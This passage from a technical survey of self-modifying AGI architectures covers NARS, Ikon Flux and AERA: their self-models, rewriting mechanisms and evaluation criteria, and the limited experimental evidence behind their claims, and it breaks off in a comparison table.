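Wang argues that a system limited to provably consistent goals would not be intelligent, and that people's love of art and games probably began as a means to other ends. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang concludes that designers should try to stop dangerous goals from becoming dominant rather than try to stop them from forming. This conflicts with the hope that a well-chosen original goal will keep a system behaving as intended. Everitt and colleagues' proof about ideal agents does not support that hope here, because it requires exact knowledge that Wang's assumption rules out.

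The argument that storing every link takes too many resources is weaker for a few important goals. A system could record why it adopted its ten strongest goals and check those reasons occasionally. This would not prevent alienation, since the reasons could be mistaken, but the robot might at least discover that it no longer uses the lobby.

### The concept of SELF and mental operations

In 2012, Thórisson and Helgasson wrote that NARS could not yet reason about its own performance, though its developers planned to add this ability. By 2018, OpenNARS, the open-source version, could do so to a limited extent.

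NARS's knowledge of itself centres on a built-in term, SELF. At first, SELF means little more than the operations the system can perform. It gains meaning as the system learns what these operations achieve and how other things relate to the system. Since NARS describes its own actions in the same form as those of others, it can imitate by analogy. In one demonstration, the researchers told OpenNARS that Michael had sold a car and then become rich. When they gave it the goal of being rich, it derived the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.28. One case is weak evidence that selling cars makes people rich, and further cases could correct the belief.

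NARS also receives information about its own reasoning. In every cycle it records which concept it selected and which tasks it derived from which others. It can use this execution trace to answer questions such as where a conclusion came from. Mental operations then let it act on its own reasoning. With them, it can:

- create one kind of task from another, such as the goal of closing the window from the information that it is cold
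- doubt a belief by lowering its confidence
- turn its attention to a concept without receiving new information about it

Another operation reports the system's overall satisfaction, based on how closely recent events matched its goals. In a second demonstration, the researchers gave OpenNARS the goal of not getting hurt. They told it that running away from a nearby wolf would keep it from getting hurt, and then that a wolf was nearby. The system ran, learned that it was unhurt and reported a satisfaction of 0.65. When asked how it could be satisfied, it answered that running away from a nearby wolf would satisfy it, with a frequency of 0.59 and a confidence of 0.40.

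OpenNARS had formed a belief about how its behaviour affected its overall success, which the 2012 version could not do, but the behaviour was running rather than reasoning. The procedures that compare beliefs and divide up processing time remain in the program code, and Wang and colleagues write that the system generally cannot examine them and cannot modify them. They describe the self-related mechanism as preliminary. Their examples are short, edited exchanges that show what the system can represent, but don't compare its performance with and without the mental operations.

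Satisfaction also affects control automatically, as NARS raises the priority of beliefs that helped to satisfy a goal. In strongly emotional situations, it acts on less confident conclusions. If this led the robot to consider useful beliefs sooner, it would learn faster, which would be a modest form of meta-learning under a fixed formula. NARS has no meta-learning by Thórisson and Helgasson's stricter definition.

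### Experiments with NARS

The clearest evidence that NARS adapts well comes from an experiment with the cart-pole task, in which a learner moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. Eberding and Thórisson (2021) trained several learners on one version of the task, changed it, and then restored the original. Most learners did worse after the change, some much worse. They did even worse when the original task returned, because they had not kept what they learned in the first phase. Only NARS performed about as well in the last phase as in the first.

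This result fits the design, since a belief with plenty of evidence can survive a period when other beliefs are more useful. It is evidence that NARS retains what it learns. Testing whether the system had also become a better learner would require new tasks.

*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) considers NARS as a substitute for reinforcement learning in tasks that require a sequence of actions. It compares Q-learning with OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS built for practical real-time use. ONA has performed broadly as well as Q-learning on the arcade games Space Invaders and Pong, and with a simulated robot on a grid.

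The two methods choose actions differently, even when their scores are similar. Xu points out that a standard reinforcement learner selects the action with the highest expected return, even if every return is negative. It can do nothing only if its designers include that as an action. NARS does nothing unless an operation has enough support. It also needs no fixed reward function, so a new goal can change its behaviour without retraining.

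Some recent work uses ONA only as a reasoning engine. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark of reasoning problems written as Narsese programs, which ONA runs to produce the answers. The benchmark includes only problems that ONA answered correctly, so it can test how well other systems write Narsese but not how often ONA reasons correctly. It also does not test self-programming, because ONA is given the programs rather than writing them.

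### Why the logic and the control rules stay fixed

NARS can learn anything it can express in Narsese, but it cannot change the grammar of Narsese, the inference rules, the basic control routines or the set of mental operations. Programmers write and revise these in an ordinary language such as Java. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists the second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, published in 2025, as the up-to-date formal account.

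Wang and colleagues give two reasons for fixing this core. They quote Douglas Hofstadter's remark that "below every tangled hierarchy lies an inviolate level", meaning that something must stay fixed however much of a system can change. They also argue that proposals for deeper self-modification, such as the Gödel machine, are unrealistic because they usually assume that a system can be sure a change will improve it and has enough computing power to work this out. A system that never has enough knowledge or resources cannot meet these requirements.

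The first reason shows that some level must be fixed, but not that it must include all the inference and control rules. The second sets a higher standard for changes to the core than NARS applies anywhere else. The robot will take the lift based on an uncertain belief, so it could in principle try a new control rule in the same way. The best defence of the higher standard is that errors in the core are harder to correct. Later trips will provide evidence against a wrong belief about the lift, but a robot with a faulty revision rule will misjudge that evidence.

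This defence is stronger for the logic than for the control rules, since a poor choice of what to think about wastes time without corrupting the system's beliefs. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) criticises the control rules directly, calling the NARS algorithm "very naive" because it has difficulty avoiding useless inferences and reaching significant results in time. It proposes training the system by reinforcement learning to select statements and rules, treating selection as a skill that nobody can fully spell out. AERA shares many of NARS's assumptions, but *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a paper on AERA, suggests that the NARS design may be too complicated for both learning and using knowledge. It concedes that AERA is less good at abstraction.

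Xu found a flaw in how NARS handles avoidance that illustrates a drawback a fixed logic can have. Earlier versions usually represented "avoid getting hurt" as the goal of being not hurt. Suppose a system has learned that pressing a button is followed by no injury 90 percent of the time, but that pressing it while a light is on leads to injury 70 percent of the time. The system should leave the button alone when the light is on, and has no reason to press it at other times. But because pressing usually precedes being not hurt, backward reasoning treats it as a way to achieve the goal. The system therefore presses the button, and may do so even when the light is on, because 0.9 is greater than 0.7.

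More experience would not solve this problem, because both beliefs are accurate. The error is to treat avoiding an event as pursuing its absence. Xu therefore added a new kind of sentence, the anti-goal, for events to avoid. Xu also added a mental operation called "prevent" for cases where avoiding something requires action.

Xu tested the repair on a minimal system with a light, a button, food and injury. The system pressed the button at random for 80 cycles and then acted on its conclusions for another 80. It learned to press when this produced food or prevented injury, and not to press when this caused injury or prevented food. Xu chose these four small cases to check the logic and did not test the repair in a full version of NARS.

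The repair involved both architecture and content. To recognise prevention, a system has to notice that an event follows when the system does not act and does not follow when it acts. Xu wrote this principle in Narsese as a piece of knowledge, so a running system that already had the "prevent" operation could in principle learn it. Anti-goals required changes to the grammar and the inference rules, which only a programmer could make.

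## Programs that rewrite programs: Ikon Flux

Nivel designed Ikon Flux so that a running system can change much more of itself than NARS can. An Ikon Flux system consists of a very large number of small programs that create, change and switch off one another. Other programs can also rewrite the programs that make these changes.

### Two kinds of autonomy

*Self-Programming* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2009) uses the Mars rovers of the time to distinguish two kinds of autonomy. If an alien appeared in front of a rover's cameras, people on Earth would probably notice, but the rover would continue its mission until engineers uploaded new software. The rover has behavioural autonomy, meaning that it selects and tunes goals and behaviours that its programmers wrote for situations they described in advance. A system with structural autonomy rebuilds the programs that generate its goals and behaviour.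 Such a rover would look for interesting facts in general and could write itself a new mission when it found one.

By this standard, CLARION is behaviourally autonomous, because its supervisor chooses from settings and methods that the designers listed. NARS is harder to classify because it composes new procedures and derives new goals, but always by the same inference rules.

The idea of structural autonomy comes from the biologist Francisco Varela's work on living systems. A cell produces the molecules it is made of, including the ones that do the producing. Operational closure is the software equivalent, in which a network of programs continually produces the programs it is made of. A system that is closed in this sense still senses and acts on the world.

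Semantic closure concerns how the system guides this process. To rewrite itself sensibly, a system needs descriptions of what its programs do, what resources they use and whether recent changes helped. For the delivery robot, one description might be "the program for lift journeys fails when the lobby is crowded". In a semantically closed system, these descriptions guide the rewriting, which in turn produces and updates them. Semantic closure keeps Smith's two-way connection between a process and its description, and also requires the system to write the description itself.

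Nivel and Thórisson know of no way for a system with either kind of closure to arise spontaneously, so people write its first programs, models, goals and examples of behaviour. This initial set, called the bootstrap segment, also includes some programming skills.

### Objects, programs and control values

Ikon Flux is a foundation for building agents, not an agent itself. It consists of a programming language and an executive, the fixed interpreter that runs programs in that language. Nivel needed a new language because ordinary programming languages suit human readers. A program can hardly recover the functions and classes of an ordinary compiled program from memory, let alone work out their purpose.

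Code in Ikon Flux consists of graphs of short, linked fragments, each 64 bytes long. A program contains a pattern, which specifies the input it responds to, and outputs, which specify the code it will produce. It is stateless, meaning that it remembers nothing from one run to the next, and it has no side effects. Another program can therefore determine what it does from its code alone.

Programs are also data in this language, so one program can take another as input or produce one as output.

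All the programs run in parallel, and each reacts when something in memory fits its pattern. A pattern can specify details at any depth. For example, it might match every program that contains an instruction to enter the lift. It can also match a combination of related objects, even if they are stored on different computers. Soar's rules cannot inspect one another in this way.

Every object carries three control values:

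- intensity determines whether programs can use the object as input
- activation determines whether the object can run, if it is a program
- resilience determines how long the object lasts

Thórisson and Helgasson explain that the system processes an input only if both the input and at least one program that accepts it have high enough control values. These values therefore ration computing time, which matters when there are far more programs than the computer can run at once.

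The executive also keeps records of what the programs do. When a function starts, the executive adds a process object to memory. When the function ends, it adds a completion object, which refers to the process object and gives the running time, the resources used and the program that stopped the function, if one did. Process objects also record past rewrites. These records form an execution trace in the same language as everything else, so any program can respond to it, unlike the derivation records in Soar.

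### One rewriting step

The following example is an invented illustration. Suppose that the delivery robot runs on Ikon Flux, that a program needs an activation of at least 0.5 to run, and that memory contains these objects:

- R, a program that responds to a parcel for room 12 by producing the goal of taking the east corridor (activation 0.7)
- a process object showing that R ran at nine o'clock
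- L, a report that the nine o'clock parcel arrived late (intensity 0.8)
- W, a program that repairs route choices (activation 0.9)

W's pattern has three linked parts: a report of a late parcel, a record of the program that chose the route, and the goal of taking a corridor, which is inside that program's code.

1. The executive finds that L, the process object and R together fit W's pattern.
2. W produces a new program, R′, which is a copy of R with the loading bay in place of the east corridor. R′ has an activation of 0.6.
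3. W lowers R's activation from 0.7 to 0.4.
4. The executive records that W produced R′ and changed R, and that the run took three milliseconds.

When the next parcel for room 12 arrives, R′ responds instead of R. R stays in memory until its resilience runs out, so another program could reactivate it if the loading bay turned out to be slower.

So far the robot has only changed a route. But W is also an object, so another program could respond to the records from step 4, find that W's new routes usually lead to more late deliveries, and replace W with a version that waits for five late parcels before it changes anything. The robot would then have changed how it learns routes. In Koch's scheme this change is structural, and it is also reflexive because the robot used a record of its own rewriting to select it. For a Soar agent to do the same, a rule would have to rewrite the chunking mechanism.

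### How the system judges its programs

W rated R on a single late parcel. Ikon Flux has a more general method, which rates each object by its contribution to a reference process, such as completing a delivery. The rating depends on the object's place in the chains of rewriting that led to success or failure, and it affects the object's control values. A program would become more active if it often contributed to successful deliveries and less active if it contributed to failures. Programmers supply some reference processes. The system can create others when it discovers something new, and these can also decay.

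The most basic standards are the system's internal drives, which Nivel and Thórisson call pregnances, a term from the mathematician René Thom. A drive aims at a general kind of thing, and a goal is a specific instance of it. Hunger, for example, is a drive that will make a famished dog eat anything edible, while eating a particular bone is a goal. On request, the executive calculates any object's distance from a drive, which is the time taken by the shortest chain of rewrites that leads from the object to a change in the drive's intensity. If seeing a charger could lead the robot to recharge in 40 seconds by one chain and 90 by another, the distance would be 40 seconds.

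Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs illustrate how learning could follow from this. At first, meat makes the dog salivate and a bell does not. After the bell has come before the meat several times, programs that look for recurring patterns could connect the bell with the satisfaction of hunger, then write a new program that goes directly from the bell to salivation. Nivel and Thórisson describe this as a typical way to build such learning in Ikon Flux, but they report no experiment with it.

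### Why there is no planner or attention module

Most cognitive architectures have named modules for planning, attention and memory. Ikon Flux "neither defines nor allows any opaque, coarse-grained axiomatic constructs" of this kind. The system's programs could run a built-in planner but could not read or rewrite it. If the planner is made of ordinary objects instead, the system can improve it as the robot improved W.

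The control values take the place of an attention module because they determine which inputs and programs the system processes. Planning consists of writing a plan and a program to carry it out. The executive helps by reasoning backwards from a goal to what would achieve it, but the programs have to limit the search, and the executive supplies no heuristics for this. Objects with high enough resilience stay where they are and serve as long-term memory.

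Programmers can build larger structures, such as a planner, by hand from existing objects, or the system's own code can produce them. To encourage the latter, the bootstrap segment contains "architectural" code that looks for groups of programs that work together stably, so that the system can treat each group as a unit. Nivel and Thórisson say that nobody yet knows how to do this in a general and deterministic way. Soar's designers gave their agents a decision procedure that works from the first cycle, whereas an Ikon Flux system with a poor bootstrap segment might never develop an adequate one.

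### What the system cannot rewrite

The executive matches patterns, runs programs and keeps records in the same way however much the programs change. The running system also cannot alter the language's primitive types, operators and functions, although it can combine them into programs that nobody foresaw. Programmers can add new primitives.

Device drivers and the low-level processing of sound and video stay in ordinary code on separate machines. Nivel and Thórisson call these external sub-systems. The rewriting programs communicate with the sub-systems through an interface and cannot read their code. Only the sub-systems' functions have side effects, so the robot acts on the world entirely through code it cannot change.

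Internal sub-systems have partial protection. Suppose the robot groups all its programs for lift journeys into one sub-system with its own copy of the executive. Programs outside the group can read its code but not write to it, while programs inside can read and write the whole memory. A faulty battery-charging program therefore cannot damage the lift programs, but the lift programs can still damage themselves and anything else that lacks the same protection.

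As of 2009, the developers also kept a significant part of the bootstrap segment "away from evolution", notably the architectural code and the internal drives. They chose this for that stage of development, though the language would have allowed these parts to change. Because the drives are the ultimate standard for judging every other change, protecting them prevented the system from entering Koch's evaluative regime. It also made operational closure incomplete, since the network did not produce the protected parts and could not replace them.

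Goertzel's objection about infrastructure also applies to Ikon Flux, because it resembles his imaginary system A, which has a thin operating layer. Like Soar's mechanisms, Ikon Flux's executive never changes, but Ikon Flux's designers put far less into the fixed part.

### What Nivel built and ran

Work on Ikon Flux started in 1998. The published accounts describe one running system, Loki, which used version 1.6 and took part in a play, *Roma Amor*, at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie in Paris in 2005. Loki controlled the stage machinery in response to the actors and the development of the drama. During rehearsals it adjusted its reactions under the director's guidance, and the actors adjusted to it. It ran unsupervised during performances. Loki operated for 20 days in total and contained about 300,000 objects on average.

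Loki is good evidence that a system made of tiny rewriting programs can run real equipment in real time, among unpredictable people and with a script that kept changing. Nivel and Thórisson also conclude that such systems can adapt over short and long periods. This is harder to assess because they did no formal evaluation, which they attribute to time and money pressure. They give no error rate, no comparison with a version of Loki that could not rewrite itself, and no example of a program that Loki wrote. Its adjustments might have come from new code, from changes in control values or from the people who supervised the rehearsals.

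In their speed tests, rewriting sped up well under a constant load as they added processors, but the network between the computers severely limited how much work the system could take on. They planned a version 2.0 for faster hardware. Nivel's 2007 technical report is titled *Ikon Flux 2.0*, but that version was still only planned in 2009, so the system that ran in Paris was an earlier one.

*Achieving Artificial General Intelligence Through Peewee Granularity* (Thórisson and Nivel, 2009) states that systems built in Ikon Flux "exhibit deep learning of new skills", but presents no data. "Deep learning" here does not refer to deep neural networks. Thórisson is more cautious in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (2009). He writes that Loki showed the theory works on existing hardware, but that much remains to be done on how to construct, debug, operate and analyse such systems. He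 could not say whether components need to be this small.

Thórisson and Helgasson nevertheless gave Ikon Flux the highest autonomy score in their 2012 review, 17 out of 20. CLARION, LIDA and NARS each received 15, and Soar received 7. The reviewers credited Ikon Flux with meta-learning because its models of its own operation allow it to reconfigure itself. But they called the score only indicative and acknowledged a lack of demonstrations of either learning or meta-learning, so their ratings of these two abilities were based on the system's design.

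Koch's transfer test could in principle have provided a demonstration. It would compare a copy of Loki from the first rehearsal with a copy from the last by measuring how quickly each adapted to an unfamiliar play. None of the accounts of Loki reports such a test.

Thórisson and Helgasson expected a thorough evaluation of the principles to come from the project developing AERA. Nivel and Thórisson explain in *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems* (2013) that AERA's language, Replicode, kept the three control values but renamed "intensity" to "saliency". Replicode also kept the practice of recording every operation in memory. OpenAERA's *Replicode* still describes the language as neither fully implemented nor fully explored.

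## Learned models as the running program: AERA

An Ikon Flux system can rewrite its own programs, but its programmers must first supply the code that determines what to change. AERA adds a general procedure for determining this. It learns small programs called models, each of which links a cause to an effect, and uses them to predict events, plan actions and control when other models run. The learned models therefore make up much of the program that an AERA system runs.

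OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the terms in AERA's name. "Autocatalytic" means that the system's own operation expands and changes its components, "endogenous" means that it maintains itself from within, and "reflective" means that it controls its own reorganisation. The European Union funded the original project from 2009 to 2012.

The idea of building knowledge from small units of cause and effect predates AERA. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of such work, treats AERA's models as a form of "schema", the term Gary Drescher used for similar units in the late 1980s. Nivel and Thórisson considered building on Drescher's system but decided against it, partly because it could not model its own operation and could not adapt when computing time ran short.

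### Running a model forwards and backwards

A model has a left-hand pattern for the cause, a right-hand pattern for the effect, and equations called guards that connect the variables in the two. Suppose the delivery robot runs on AERA and has a model of its own movement. The left-hand pattern is "the robot is at position x and moving at speed v", and the right-hand pattern is "the robot is at position y one period later". The forward guard is:

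y = x + v × period

If the robot is at the 10-metre mark of a corridor, moving at 2 metres per second, and the period is 3 seconds, the model predicts that it will reach 10 + 2 × 3 = 16 metres. Other guards calculate when this should happen, so the executive can check the prediction at that time.

The same model runs backwards when its right-hand pattern matches a goal. Suppose the robot has to be at the 13-metre mark in 3 seconds. The backward guard is v = (y − x)/period, which gives (13 − 10)/3 = 1 metre per second. Moving at that speed becomes a subgoal, which may match the right-hand pattern of another model whose left-hand pattern is a motor command.

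Nivel and Thórisson used each model for both prediction and planning so that every tested prediction would also test knowledge the robot uses to plan. A system can test a prediction by waiting to see what happens, but when a plan fails, the fault may lie in the choice of subgoal and not in the knowledge behind it. If the robot kept separate knowledge for predicting and acting, it could reliably test only the knowledge used for predicting.

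Models form chains because the output of one can match a pattern in another. Predictions travel up these chains from the sensors, while goals travel down from the drives, which are permanent top-level goals that programmers supply. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" is too general for any sensor to confirm. Programmers therefore also write a few top-level models that connect the drives to observable events, such as a reward from the owner. These drives and models form part of the seed, the small amount of code and knowledge with which an AERA system starts. (Ikon Flux's equivalent was the bootstrap segment.)

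### From a surprise to a new model

AERA looks for a new model when a goal succeeds although no model predicted it, or when a prediction fails. The executive prepares for both events by creating a program called a targeted pattern extractor for each goal and prediction. The extractor buffers potentially relevant inputs until the deadline.

Suppose the robot has the goal of getting through a locked door, and the door unexpectedly opens after someone holds a badge to a reader. The buffer contains the badge, a ringing phone and the robot's latest position. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* describes what the extractor does next:

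1. It checks whether any model had predicted that the door would open, and stops if one had.
2. It removes inputs that have already triggered a model or that the system has already grouped into a larger pattern. The robot's position drops out here.
3. It puts the remaining inputs in order of time.
4. It pairs each of them with the outcome to make a candidate model, such as "a badge at the reader opens the door" or "a ringing phone opens the door".
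5. It replaces particular values, such as the number of the door, with variables, and looks for guards that connect the variables on the two sides.

When several inputs overlap in time, the extractor combines them into one pattern, for example a badge at the reader while its light is green. If a variable still has no source, the extractor searches further back in the buffer for an event that could supply it. It discards any model whose predictions have no deadline, because the system could not test it.

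The guards come from a short list of templates for linear equations. If the robot had not yet learned how it moves, the extractor might find a position of 10 and a speed of 2 in the buffer, followed three seconds later by a position of 16. The equation 10 + 2 × 3 = 16 fits one template, but 10 + 6 = 16 and 10 × 1.6 = 16 fit two others. One observation is not enough to tell which is right. If the robot next starts from the 20-metre mark at 1 metre per second, the three equations give positions of 23, 26 and 32 metres after three seconds, and only the first is correct.

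The procedure assumes that the earlier event is the cause. Nivel and Thórisson found that this assumption works for some models but also produces many faulty ones, such as the one about the phone. AERA therefore depends heavily on what happens to a model after the system creates it.

### How a model survives

The executive monitors every prediction and keeps a score for each model:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

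A model that has been right 8 times out of 9 scores 8/10, or 0.8, and one that has been right on its only attempt scores 1/2, or 0.5. The score equals the frequency of a NARS belief multiplied by its confidence when k has its usual value of 1, so both systems give little weight to a short record.

If a model's reliability falls below a first threshold, the executive phases it out. The model still makes predictions and the executive still checks them, but working models can no longer use those predictions. The model returns to service if its reliability recovers. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, the executive deletes it.

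A long record could make this process too slow. A model that has been right 900 times out of 1,000 would need more than 800 failures in a row to fall below 0.5, even if somebody had rebuilt the corridor it describes. The executive therefore calculates a temporary score from a fixed number of trials and uses it to decide which models to phase in or out.

AERA can learn the circumstances in which a model is right. In the developers' example, a system wants to reach Reykjavik University and has a model that any bus will take it there, whatever the bus's colour, line number or licence plate. Two yellow buses on line 19 get it there, but yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 do not. From the two successes, the system learns a precondition that favours yellow buses on line 19 with any plate. After the two failures, it adds a precondition that blocks the model for yellow buses in general and a further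 model that exempts line 19. These preconditions are models too, so later evidence can strengthen or remove them.

A precondition is a control rule because it determines when another model may run. By Koch's definitions, learning one is therefore arguably a structural change, while learning that a badge opens a door is a local change. But the procedure that creates models and preconditions does not change, because pattern extraction, the guard templates and the scoring formula all belong to the executive. In the Ikon Flux example, by contrast, other programs could replace W, the program that repaired routes.

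AERA's developers contrast it with the Gödel machine because AERA relies on experience instead of proof and makes only very small changes. A new model starts with low reliability, so it should have little influence until it has succeeded several times, and the system deletes a model only after it has failed. The developers argue that this removes the need for protection against destructive rewrites, but concede that revisions would be useless in an environment that was too deceptive. These safeguards are also weaker where the system has no established model to compete with the new one, so a robot on its first day in a new building might act on a poor model.

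### Deciding what to process and what to learn

AERA creates far more work than it can finish. Each job applies one program to one input, and the executive starts with the jobs that have the highest priority. For a model making a prediction, the priority is:

priority = utility of the model × urgency of the input × likelihood of the input

A model's utility depends on how valuable its unachieved goals are. Urgency rises as the input's deadline approaches. If an input is a prediction, its likelihood is the product of the reliabilities of the models that led to it.

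Suppose a robot predicts that a trolley will block the corridor. The prediction has a deadline in 10 seconds and comes from two models with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With an urgency of 0.9, it contributes 0.65 to the priority. Another prediction, that the lift will be busy, has a likelihood of 0.95, but its deadline is in 90 seconds and its urgency is only 0.1, so it contributes about 0.1. If the models that would process the two predictions are equally useful, the robot processes the trolley prediction first. It may never process the lift prediction, because the executive cancels jobs whose priority becomes negligible.

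Attention in AERA is the result of this ordering, which also covers the case that LIDA's developers left open, a shortage of computing time.

Planning uses the same jobs. Before the robot commits to a subgoal, it spends half of a fixed period working backwards to further subgoals and the other half predicting what would happen if it achieved them. It drops a subgoal if pursuing it would cause a more valuable goal to fail, or if the robot has a better way to get the same result.

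Learning has to compete for time too. AERA groups similar predictions into classes, such as predictions of when the lift will arrive, and records the success rate of each class. Its incentive to learn about a class of predictions depends on how far that rate has fallen:

ΔSR = current success rate − highest success rate so far

learning incentive = −L × ΔSR if ΔSR < −T, and otherwise 0

T is a threshold that stops the system from reacting to small changes, and L sets the importance of learning relative to other work. If the success rate for lift predictions falls from 0.9 to 0.6, ΔSR is −0.3. The incentive is then 0.3L if T is less than 0.3, and zero if T is 0.4. The executive multiplies the incentive by other values, including the utility of the model that made the failed prediction, to set the priority of the learning jobs.

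This formula directs effort to parts of the world that the robot used to understand better. It gives no incentive to learn about a class whose success rate has always been 0.3, since the rate has not fallen. For goals, the developers wanted an incentive that responds to an unexplained rise in success. The published formula would not produce one, because it requires ΔSR to be positive and the current success rate can't exceed the highest rate up to and including the present. The software may calculate the change differently.

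### How AERA can model itself

Like Ikon Flux, AERA keeps an execution trace that its programs can use as input. Each prediction adds a record of the model used, its input and its output. A model with such a record in its left-hand pattern predicts what happens after another model runs. A model with the record in its right-hand pattern predicts whether another model will succeed. The preconditions in the bus example work the second way, so a basic kind of self-modelling is part of ordinary learning in AERA.

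The executive also measures its own performance, for instance how far it lags behind its deadlines and what share of jobs it has cancelled. In addition, it accepts commands that change how it works, much as a motor accepts a command to turn. An overloaded system could:

- ignore goals and predictions below a higher likelihood, which shortens its chains of reasoning
- raise the reliability thresholds, so that fewer models stay active
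- delete models that it has not used for some time
- lower the priority of its less important drives
- simulate less far ahead before choosing a subgoal
- search a shorter stretch of time for possible causes when it creates models

Since the measurements and the commands have the same form as everything else in memory, an AERA system could in principle learn the connection between them. It might learn the model "raising the reliability threshold reduces the delay". When the robot later had the goal of catching up, the system would run this model backwards to produce the command to raise the threshold.

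All of these are runtime parameter adjustments. The last one also changes how the system learns, because the robot would find causes faster but miss those that act slowly. If the robot learned when to make this change, and so learned better, that would be meta-learning. In Koch's scheme, it would also be a structural and reflexive change. The robot's drives would stay the same, because the designers bar the system from rewriting its motivations. One AERA system can also supervise another, but this is self-modification only if the two are considered one system.

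AERA's best-known results did not use any of this. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* states that self-modelling for meta-control was implemented and operational, but that S1, the agent in the experiments, did not use it. The developers also planned to let a system compile a reliable sequence of models into machine code, which would run faster but be harder to revise. They left that for later work as well.

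### Learning to hold an interview

S1 had to learn how to conduct an interview by observing two people. The people sat at separate computers and saw each other as animated figures at a virtual desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and other software recognised their words and measured the pitch of their voices. S1 received all of this data in real time. Once it could accurately predict the main types of event, it took the place of either the interviewer or the interviewee.

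In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres, in sentences such as "take the cube and put it there". S1's seed contained:

- four commands, for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing
- categories for the incoming data, such as colour, type of object, speech and each person's role
- models of what the commands do, for example that a grabbed object becomes attached to the hand
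- top-level goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question

S1 observed about 17 turns in roughly two and a half minutes, then performed both roles without any errors that the developers could find in the videos. It had learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, that it had to grab an object before moving it, and that, as the interviewer, it could get an object moved by asking. S1 interpreted "it" as the object with the highest priority in the scheduler that divided up its computing time.

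The second experiment used a 100-word vocabulary and a conversation about recycling. The objects included a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper, and the interviewee said things like "plastic is made from petroleum". The seed added rewards for speaking when S1 was the interviewee and for getting the other person to speak when it was the interviewer. It contained no grammar and no list of permitted sentences. S1 needed about 20 hours of observation this time, or some 8,000 turns, because the sentences could vary in many more ways. Afterwards, the developers again found no errors in its word order, gestures, answers or timing.

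They also compared the recordings using a statistical method that searches for events that recur in the same order at similar intervals. The timing of questions and answers was similar whether S1 took part or two people spoke to each other. The more complex patterns were richer when two people spoke, because S1 had a smaller repertoire of behaviour.

One episode suggests that S1 had learned more than a fixed sequence. S1 had observed an interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview to stay within a time limit. When S1 was the interviewer, the interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, a situation S1 had never observed. S1 predicted that the interview would run over and its goals would fail, so it interrupted early.

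The evidence has serious gaps. Two of AERA's developers played the people whom S1 observed, and in the second experiment S1 was tested with one of the same people. The developers argue that S1's skills should extend to others because the conversations were unscripted, but they did not test this with strangers. They also did not compare S1 with another learning program on the same data, or with a version of S1 that lacked preconditions or the learning incentive, so there is no way to tell which parts of AERA the results depended on. The developers reported "no errors" based on their own inspection of the videos.

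The experiments partly provide the demonstration of real-time self-change that McCall and Franklin had requested. S1's models were executable, and it learned the ones it needed for the interview as the data came in. But the same fixed procedure produced them all, and nobody measured whether S1 became better at learning. The two experiments cannot show whether it did, because they differed in difficulty and the published account includes no comparison of a new S1 with one that had already learned the first task.

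### AERA after the interviews

The developers acknowledged that the 2013 version had trouble with hidden causes and could not recognise that two things were similar or equivalent, because it learned only from surprises. It also lacked curiosity, in the sense of forming a hypothesis and acting to test it. They had experimented with random movements to start learning, but this depended on goals they inserted by hand, so they left it out of S1. They considered scaling necessary for any claim to self-improvement in general, but wrote that it was too early to judge whether the design would scale up.

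Later research took up several of these problems. Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* lists papers on transferring knowledge between tasks (2020), analogy (2022 and 2024), systems that explain themselves (2023) and planning (2024), along with Arash Sheikhlar's 2024 doctoral thesis on generalising from causes. The 2021 paper on what Thórisson calls the explanation hypothesis argues that general learners must be able to inspect their own knowledge and their progress in learning. Self-modelling has a more central role here than it had in S1, though only as a hypothesis about what such learners need.

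In 2026, OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* described the system, now also called Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture, as still under development. Cisco Systems has funded the work since 2019. The page calls AERA the only implemented system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement. That claim goes well beyond the S1 experiments, which showed an agent acquiring a skill but did not test whether one improvement made the next easier.

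IIIM, the Icelandic institute that publishes AERA's open-source code, provides a checklist of functions that it has demonstrated, explained or documented. Learning from the unexpected achievement of an ordinary goal is unmarked in every column, although it was one of the two main triggers for learning in the 2013 design. Resolving conflicts between predictions is also unmarked, and meta-control is not on the list. An unmarked function may still exist in the code, but users have no listed demonstration of it to examine.

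The project's statements about experimentation are similarly hard to assess. OpenAERA's *Methodology* states that AERA now learns causal models by performing experiments and uses feedback on its predictions through a meta-control mechanism. Both would address weaknesses of S1, but the page presents no data. Taking actions to test which of two conflicting preconditions is right would clearly be an experiment, but IIIM's checklist leaves that function unmarked.

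Two of AERA's developers later worked on a different system, Holon. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) equate general intelligence with "work on command", the ability to respond at any time to a change in the task or the environment. For example, a factory system might have to immediately stop assembling one product and start on another, with a few new tools and a list of defects to avoid. It would have to reuse what it already knew, without pausing to retrain.

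Holon learns a language for describing its world and how to interpret that language. When a prediction fails, it updates its interpreter's state to reduce the error. In AERA, a failed prediction leads to new or revised models, but the executive that interprets them stays the same. Steunebrink and colleagues also want Holon to check that combining pieces of knowledge preserves safety constraints, such as keeping a robot out of a forbidden area of a factory floor. They cite the 2013 work on AERA but do not call Holon its successor, and their paper describes the design but reports no experiment.

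## Why some designs can change their structure and others cannot

The table compares what each of the six architectures can read about itself, what it can change while running, and what its designers fixed. The last column gives the evaluation criterion, which is the standard the system uses to keep or reject a change.

| Architecture | Can read | Can change | Fixed | Evaluation criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
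| Soar | Impasses, other status data, past episodes | Adds rules; tunes numerical preferences | Decision procedure, chunking, update formulas | A result in the substate; reward |
| CLARION | Statistics on its performance and learning | Rules, network weights, goals, learning settings | The subsystems and the available learning methods | Goals and drives |
| LIDA | Recent broadcasts and other internal events | Memories, schemes, what it attends to | The cognitive cycle and the rules of learning | Feelings; later reinforcement |
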